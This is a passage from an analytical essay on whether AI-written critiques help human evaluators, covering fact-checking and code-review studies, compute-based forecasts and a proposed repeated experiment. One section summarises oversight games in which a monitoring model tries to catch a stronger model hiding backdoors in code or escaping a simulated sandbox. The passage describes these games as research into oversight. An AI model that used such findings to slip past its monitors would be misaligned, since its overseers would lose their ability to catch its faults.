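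Here *s* is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, and the difference in accuracy is 10.8 points. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 1.6 points, which people could get without evaluating any of the model's reasoning.

The researchers then gave different groups of about 70 people different parts of the assistant's output. These were the results on the 280 sentences, with accuracy averaged over individuals and not decided by majority vote:

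| Help shown | Overall accuracy | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | no significant change | 86% | significantly worse |
| The same, plus the model's confidence | no significant change | 84% | significantly worse |
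| Two full outputs, arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts followed it whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance, meaning that a wrong verdict makes people less accurate than they would have been alone. Showing only the verdict and the model's confidence had the same effect. Search results combined with quotations were the only assistance that made people more accurate when the model was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Software had checked that each quotation came from the web page, so people could rely on the wording even if the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

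It mattered which sentences people saw because this changed how selectively they had to overturn the model's verdicts to beat the deference baseline. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they had to overturn wrong verdicts only about 1.5 times as readily as right ones, and people with the quotations did so about three times as readily. Over the whole set, the required ratio was seven, and assisted people who rated every sentence did not outperform the model.

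The opposing arguments neither helped nor misled people, who may have ignored them. This result seems to conflict with the benefit that Recchia and colleagues found when the model was wrong. But the assistant had not been trained to argue both sides, and it produced twice as much text as the next-longest form of help. People rating many sentences in a row may not read two long arguments about each one.

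None of the displays showed only a critique. The closest showed quotations and reasoning but no verdict. It helped people when the model's conclusion was right and did not significantly harm them when it was wrong, but their overall gain was not significant. This is a mild reason for critics to give evaluators a specific objection and its source without a verdict.

The headline figure of 91.3% comes from a further round, in which Jain and colleagues opened the version with quotations to everyone in their pool, including previous participants. The majority votes on the 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time. The comparison with 89.3% for unaided people is not entirely fair, because the unaided votes came from the first round, when raters had less practice. The researchers had also chosen the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

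A later round suggests that practice accounts for much of the difference. Dividing the work between people and the model still improved accuracy, but assisting the people no longer did. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set, up from 75.1%. Combining the model's confident verdicts with unaided majority votes gave 90.3%. Showing the voters the quotations gave 90.5%, a difference well within noise, and showing them the full output with its confidence gave 88.9%. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 74.1% of the time alone and 70.0% with the full output.

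Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. All of the displays also slowed raters down, so a company would have to weigh any gain in accuracy against collecting fewer ratings in the same time.

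### Where assistance beat the model and where it did not

| Experiment | Help | Compared with unaided people | Compared with accepting the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, summaries | Model-written critiques | No clear gain | Not measured |
| McAleese and colleagues, program pairs | Model-written critiques | No clear gain | Not measured |
| Bowman and colleagues, facts and reading | Conversation | Better | Better |
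| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Conversation | Better | Worse |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Answer, reasoning and web research | About the same | About the same |
| Jain and colleagues, early rounds | Quotations, on doubtful sentences only | Better | Better |
| Jain and colleagues, practiced raters | Quotations, on doubtful sentences only | About the same | Better |

In both experiments where people and the model beat the model alone, the people could contribute something the model lacked. Bowman's participants probably knew some of the answers, and Jain's raters were better than the assistant on the sentences they received. This fits a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite. The review found that combining people with an AI system tended to beat both when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than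 the system alone when the system was better. Critics are meant for the second situation, where the model is better at the task and the evaluator still has to find its mistakes.

The evidence also differed in how easily people could use it. Jain's raters got a few short quotations about one sentence. Recchia's freelancers had the whole web, but they had to find the relevant page and recognize that it settled the question. McAleese's contractors had the complete programs but could not run them, which was the one quick way to check a reported bug. Evidence helped when someone had already narrowed it down to what the evaluator needed, and a good critique should narrow it down in the same way.

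Assistance can fail to improve judgment when a task is too easy or too hard. Jain's practiced raters already judged well, and help added little. If a task is so hard that people can't tell a good objection from a bad one, they can only guess or defer. Wen, Lou and colleagues found their clearest gain from critiques between these extremes, on school mathematics questions that graduates answered correctly about two thirds of the time. But other people had written those critiques, so participants did not have to decide how far to trust a model, and there was no model verdict for comparison. Moderate difficulty also does not guarantee a gain. In Recchia's second study, people who did their own research were right 73% of the time, and the model's help did not improve on that.

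A weak baseline can also make a method look successful. In earlier experiments on debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge, researchers often compared debate with a single model assigned to argue for the right answer only half the time. A judge who always accepts that model's answer scores 50%, and debate did better. A model that argues for its own answer is much harder to beat, because it is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with any other oversight method than with a leading modern model that argued for its own answer.

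These experiments differ in task, pay, time and participants, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed. Their models are also old. Recchia and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Jain's assistant was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A stronger model would probably offer better help, but it would also leave less for people to correct. If an AI fact-checker is right 87.7% of the time, people who corrected all its mistakes would add 12.3 percentage points. At 97%, they could add at most three, and an experiment would need far more questions to detect even part of that gain.

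## Whether the trends can date reliable critique assistance

To say when critique assistance will reliably improve human judgment, a forecaster needs five things:

1. a measure that researchers take in the same way each time
2. a threshold, the value at which assistance counts as reliable
3. a horizontal axis that converts to calendar time
4. a slope that stays stable along that axis
5. a known link from the measure to the accuracy of human verdicts

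Researchers usually plot the quality of critics against model size, training compute or loss. To predict from these trends when critique assistance will become reliable, they also have to estimate when models will reach the necessary size, compute or loss.

| Case | Measure | Threshold | Axis | Slope | Link to human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, summaries | CD gap | Zero, perhaps | Loss, no dates | Flat | Unknown |
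| Saunders and colleagues, summaries | Share of self-critiques that are helpful | None | Loss, no dates | Rising, across five models | No clear gain when people compared answers |
| McAleese and colleagues, code | Share of inserted bugs missed | The trained critic's level | Pre-training compute | Falling, in one model family | No clear gain on program pairs |
| CRBugBench, code review | Known bug among the first five findings | None | Release date | Two models, five months apart | Assumed |
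| Recchia and colleagues, expert questions | Accuracy of verdicts | The better of working alone and deferring | None | None | Direct |
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | Accuracy of verdicts | The better of working alone and deferring | None | None | Direct |

None of these cases meets all five requirements. The cases that measure verdicts tested only one assistant each, so the only slopes available are for other measures.

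Even zero is a doubtful threshold for the CD gap. Critiques helped people find flaws in 2022 although the gap on summaries was positive, so some kinds of help don't require closing it. Closing it doesn't guarantee help either, because the gap is also zero when a model is equally poor at critiquing and discriminating.

### A gap that closes at an uncertain rate

Here is an extrapolation with invented figures. Suppose that a CD gap stands at 5 points and that yearly measurements show it closing by 0.5 points a year, with a standard error of 0.5:

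years to close = gap / yearly decline = 5 / 0.5 = 10

The point estimate for closing the gap is ten years, but it would be five years if the true decline is one standard error faster, and the gap would never close if the decline is one standard error slower. This range isn't especially cautious. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 16% chance that the gap isn't shrinking at all.

More measurements would help, but slowly. If each yearly measurement has a standard error of σ, then *n* of them fix a straight-line slope with this standard error:

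σ × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

If σ is one point, four measurements give a slope accurate to about 0.45 points a year, close to the example above. Ten measurements make it accurate to about 0.11, which narrows the estimate to between 8 and 13 years from the first measurement. But the tenth measurement comes nine years after the first, when only half a point of the gap would be left, so the forecast becomes precise too late to be of much use.

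Saunders and colleagues found that the measured gap on summaries was roughly constant across their five models, which they ordered by loss, so there is no yearly decline from which to estimate a date. A constant gap is also not good evidence that critics will fail to catch up.

### Thirty times the compute

CriticGPT offers a better starting point, because compute can be converted to time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT-style models would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as their trained critic did. If compute grows by a factor *k* each year, the wait is:

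years = ln 30 / ln *k*

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020. Elsewhere, it gives a 90% interval of four-fold to six-fold. A reasonable slow case is three-fold a year, which matches the growth of OpenAI's compute spending in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although that spending covers much more than single training runs.

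| Yearly growth | Years to 30-fold | Date, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 | Date, counting from the CriticGPT paper in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.9 | early 2025 | spring 2026 |
| 5-fold | 2.1 | spring 2025 | summer 2026 |
| 4-fold | 2.5 | late summer 2025 | late 2026 |
| 3-fold | 3.1 | spring 2026 | summer 2027 |

Changing the starting point moves the date by 15 months, slightly more than varying the growth rate across its full range does. GPT-4's release is the more defensible starting point because the estimate is in multiples of GPT-4's compute.

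However, OpenAI already had a critic at that level in June 2024, before any of these dates, because its researchers had changed the training. The 30-fold figure is best read as how much more raw compute it would take to match the gain from critic training. A forecaster who used it to predict when such a critic would arrive would have been two or three years too late.

The forecast was also wrong about compute itself. At five-fold annual growth, a typical leading model two and a half years after GPT-4 should have used about 56 times GPT-4's training compute. Most used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The largest training runs kept growing five-fold a year, but they didn't necessarily produce the best models. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor,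 GPT-4.5.

The reason was again a change in training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training ten-fold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train with the new methods performs as well as an older one that cost $200 million and $2 million. A ten-fold reduction equals about 1.4 years of growth in training compute at five-fold a year. The estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to resume with GPT-6.

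Reasoning models can also think for longer or shorter before answering, so their skill as critics depends on how much computation they use. OpenAI's later code reviewer, for example, found fewer known bugs when the team gave it less computing time. Any forecast of when critique assistance will become reliable therefore has to specify the amount of computation per answer.

The rate of progress on general measures of capability also changes. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a good enough critic needed a model 28 points better than today's, it would be two years away at the first rate and nearly five at the second.

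### What a forecaster could have said in June 2022

A forecaster who read "Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" when it appeared in June 2022, and had to predict the state of critique assistance in 2024 and 2026, could reasonably have expected much better critics within a few years. The paper reported that larger models criticized their own summaries better, and it said that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible". It also listed the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation, which suggested that an obvious improvement was still to come.

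She couldn't have said how much better, even if she had known that training compute would grow five-fold a year, or 625-fold in four years, because she had no way to convert that growth into loss on a set of human-written summaries and critiques. If she had relied on the CD gap instead, she would have predicted no progress in getting models to express what they can detect.

| Achievement | Fair forecast in June 2022 | Evidence by mid-2024 | Evidence by 2026 |
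|---|---|---|---|
| Critics write valid critiques | Likely to improve, no date | Critics caught more inserted bugs than paid reviewers | An agent found 64% of the open-source bugs that human reviewers had let through |
| People find more flaws with critiques | Already true for summaries | More comprehensive reviews of ordinary programs | Mostly acceptance rates, which don't settle it |
| People reach more accurate verdicts | No basis for a date | No clear gain on program pairs | Not shown for model-written critiques |
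| Models trained on those verdicts are better | No basis for a date | Assumed | Not shown with assisted human raters |

The first achievement arrived, but critics still raise many false alarms. The second had arrived for summaries before she made her forecast. In 2024 it extended only partly to code, because GPT-4's reviews didn't help Tufano's developers find more of the inserted flaws. The closest success on the third is Jain's study, in which selected quotations helped people judge doubtful facts, until practice erased most of the benefit. DeepSeekMath-V2 is relevant to the fourth because training against a critic improved a model's proofs. But no person judged the proofs used as training data in its last rounds, so it doesn't show that assisted human verdicts make better models.

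A careful forecaster could therefore have predicted that valid critiques would come first and better verdicts much later, if at all. This order follows more from the logic of the four achievements than from any trend.

Nobody can score a more exact forecast from 2022, because OpenAI's researchers changed what they measured. They moved from the CD gap on summaries to inserted bugs in short programs, and then to how often programmers change their code after a comment. Each was a sensible choice at the time, but none provides a continuous series from 2022 to 2026.

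### A threshold passed once, or a period with an end

The best argument for dating reliable assistance is that critics improve as models do while people stay the same, which doesn't depend on the slope of any particular trend. McAleese and colleagues conclude that language models will keep getting more intelligent, and add, "Human intelligence will not." If a person can check a stated flaw more easily than she can find it, each better critic helps her more, and at some point her verdicts with help should become more accurate than her verdicts without it and stay that way.

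The opposing argument is that the generator improves too, so its remaining mistakes become rarer and harder to criticize. People also contribute less, because they know fewer and fewer things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues think that knowledge the model lacked helped produce the encouraging results of 2022. On this view, assistance is useful for a limited period, which begins when critics become good enough and ends when the model is right so often that people do better to accept its answers.

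An illustration with invented figures shows how a better critic can coincide with a worse result. In each row, assisted people reject 5% of the model's right answers by mistake, and a better critic helps them overturn more of the wrong ones:

| Model's answers that are right | Wrong answers that people overturn | Accuracy of assisted people | Gain over accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 59% | −1 point |
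| 75% | 35% | 80% | +5 points |
| 90% | 55% | 91% | +1 point |
| 96% | 70% | 94% | −2 points |

The critic and the accuracy of assisted people both improve in every row, but assistance beats deference only in the middle two. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two rows would have predicted ever larger gains.

Defenders of a single date can reply that the 5% should fall, because better critics should make fewer false complaints and people should learn that a weak objection from a strong critic suggests the answer is right. This would keep the period open, but the rate would have to fall a long way. In the last row, people would have to reject fewer than 2.9% of right answers to beat the model. If the model were right 99% of the time and people overturned 90% of its mistakes, the limit would be about 0.9%. People also reject right answers through carelessness or misunderstanding, which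 no critic can fully prevent.

A second reply is that accuracy may be the wrong goal. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, help can be worth having even after it stops raising accuracy. In the last row, help becomes worthwhile once a missed error does about 1.7 times as much harm as a false rejection. For a security hole, the ratio could be far higher. I would not count this as reliable improvement of judgment in the sense defined earlier, but it is a good reason for a developer to keep the reviewers.

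Developers can also move to harder tasks, where the model is right less often and people have more to correct. One objection is that people will also find the critiques harder to check on these tasks. One proposed answer is a form of recursive reward modeling in which additional critics help people evaluate the original critiques. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know when this extra step would be appropriate, or whether critiques can support it effectively.

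Some evidence suggests that which side is right depends on the form of help. McAleese and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues both cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues of people and models judging arguments. When two models argued for opposite answers, judges were more accurate when the models were more persuasive. When a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, a stronger model made judges less accurate because they agreed with it more often. A more capable assistant can therefore make people more or less accurate. A critique lies somewhere between these cases, since it argues against an answer but nobody argues back.

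The disagreement is about whether people's false rejections fall as fast as the model's mistakes. Researchers have measured both in single experiments, but nobody has tracked them across generations of models. Until someone does, forecasts would be safer if they gave two dates for each kind of task, one for when assistance becomes useful and one for when it stops being useful, and allowed that it may never become useful.

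### Oversight skill as a function of general capability

One alternative is to find out how skill at oversight changes with general capability, and then forecast the capability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did the first half of this. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", often a more capable model. From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

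P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They modeled skill at the game as flat until a chatbot has enough general ability to play, then rising in a straight line until it plays as well as anyone could, and flat after that. They confirmed the pattern on a simple counting game with a known best strategy.

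Four games stood in for oversight:

| Game | What the Guard must do | How ratings changed with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through discussion | Both rose, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards rose, Houdinis stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Both rose, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
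| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guards rose, Houdinis stayed mostly level | 9.4% |

The percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a still stronger one, and so on up to a target 400 points above the first. Every step has to succeed. Debate has the best figure, but a judge choosing at random would get 50%.

Comparing the slopes makes the disagreement about a threshold or a period measurable. Suppose, with invented figures, that Guards start 100 points ahead, which gives them a 64% chance of winning. Critics and generators both gain 100 points of general ability a year, and the two slopes differ by 0.5, so the Guards' lead changes by 50 points a year. After two years, their chance of winning rises to 76% if their slope is steeper, or falls to 50% if the Houdinis' slope is steeper. Whether oversight improves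 or decays depends on which slope is steeper, and Engels and colleagues found that this varied between games.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to code review, and its slopes favored the attacker. But more capable Houdinis were only more likely to write backdoors that worked, and didn't hide them better. A backdoor worked if the program still passed its original tests and failed on an input the Houdini had chosen. The slopes alone therefore overstate the support for the claim that flaws become harder to find.

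The trends are hard to use for dating critique assistance mainly because every player and judge was a model. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to humans but fooled some models, so a model Guard can be a poor substitute for a person. An assisted person's slope might be shallower than a model's, because only the critic improves and the person still has to understand its critiques. The researchers also prompted models to deceive rather than training them to, and calculated the success rates by assuming that no skill levels off. Finally, a forecaster would also have to predict how Arena ratings will change over time to turn them into dates.

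### Capability limits from training compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to a test of whether trends hold over time. They collected benchmark scores for about 7,000 model versions and asked what score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Instead of the average score, they estimated a limit that 98% of models at that level of compute stay below:

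limit = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here *z* is the logarithm of the compute, y₀ is the starting level, *L* is the most that compute can add, and *a* and *b* set where and how steeply the curve rises. For example, the limit at 10²⁴ operations was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on an instruction-following test.

The researchers fitted the curve on models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models exceeded the old limit too often on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on instruction following. The researchers warn that a new kind of training or architecture could raise the limit without more compute, as critic training did for CriticGPT.

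This is the right kind of test, but no one has done it for critics. It would need many critics, a fixed set of flawed and sound answers, and a check against later models. It could be done with modest resources if a program can score the critiques, since Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same limits with about 20% of the evaluation budget.

Their success is more modest than it may appear, though. After the first period, which ended in June 2024, each later period in the rolling test lasted three months, and the check covered only amounts of compute that had occurred in the earlier period. It shows that a limit fitted in one quarter usually holds in the next at familiar levels of compute. A forecast of reliable assistance might have to hold for years and at levels nobody has tried. Finding an error in a program or a proof also seems more like mathematics, where the limit moved, than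 like recalling knowledge. Even a stable limit on critics' scores would not show what people do with the critiques.

### One human experiment, repeated with every generation

The remaining alternative is to measure the outcome directly. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether oversight methods beat simple deference, and whether they keep working as problems get harder and models more capable. McAleese and colleagues note that there are few long-term studies of oversight in actual use. If researchers repeated a single human experiment with each generation of models, the measure, the threshold, the calendar dates and the link to verdicts would all be part of the design, and only the rate of change would be unknown. One possible design follows.

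The task is to decide within 20 minutes, without running the code, whether a program passes a hidden set of tests. The tests give the correct verdict even when no evaluator could. Each round uses 800 new programs written by the newest generator and 200 programs from the first round, which the researchers keep secret. The researchers use the old programs to measure whether critics have improved, and the new ones to measure whether critics have kept up with the generator. They keep correct and incorrect programs in the proportion the generator produces, so that false alarms affect the results. In a pilot, they choose problems on which unaided people judge between 55% and 75% of the programs correctly. This keeps the difficulty constant for people while the model's accuracy can rise.

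The researchers assign programmers at random to four groups:

| Group | What its members see besides the problem and the program | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | First baseline |
| New critic | Critiques by the newest model, without its verdict | The assistance under test |
| Old critic | Critiques by the first round's model | Shows whether the participants or conditions have changed |
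| Verdict only | The newest model's verdict and its confidence | Shows whether critiques do more than a bare recommendation |

The deference baseline is the accuracy of the newest model's own verdicts on the same programs, so it needs no participants. The model gets the same computing budget for a verdict as for a critique. Each round recruits new people by the same rules, and each participant completes five sessions to show whether any gain fades with practice.

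For the assistance to pass a round, the group with the new critic must beat both the unaided group and the deference baseline, with the 95% confidence interval for each difference entirely above zero. The gain must still be there in the last session. Because a single success could come from luck or an unusually suitable model, the assistance counts as reliable only after it passes two consecutive rounds.

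The sample has to be large enough to detect a gain of five percentage points. In the comparison with unaided people, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% requires about 1,090 independent verdicts per group. Verdicts by the same person aren't independent. If each person judges 20 new programs and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, each group needs 1.95 times as many verdicts, or about 2,130. A group of 120 people provides 2,400 verdicts.

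For the comparison with deference, only the verdicts on which a person and the model disagree can make a difference. If they disagree on a share *D* of programs and the gain is *g*, the number of programs needed is roughly:

7.84 × (*D* − *g*²) / *g*²

With *D* at 25% and *g* at five points, that is about 780 programs, which I rounded up to 800. With four groups of 120 people, each judging 20 new and five old programs, a round takes up to 4,000 hours of work. This is far more than the first study by Recchia and colleagues required, in which 192 participants answered four questions each. They planned for an 85% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, or about four points of accuracy. But they compared people with a model whose accuracy they had fixed in advance, and they didn't need to detect a difference of that size between groups.

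The experiment gets harder to run as models improve and leave people fewer mistakes to correct. Researchers would need about 2,300 programs, three times as many as before, to detect a gain of one point when people and the model disagree on 3% of programs. A failure to pass could then mean that the period of useful assistance is over, or that the sample is too small to detect a remaining gain. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two, since a narrow interval around zero is evidence that little benefit remains.

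Even this design would give only modest advance notice. Each round would measure the gain over deference with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so four yearly rounds would estimate the slope to within about 0.8 points a year. Suppose assisted people were still four points behind the model in the fourth round and were catching up by two points a year. The estimate would be that they catch up in two more years, with a range from about a year and a half to a little over three. That range doesn't account for uncertainty in the four-point gap or for another change in how developers train critics.
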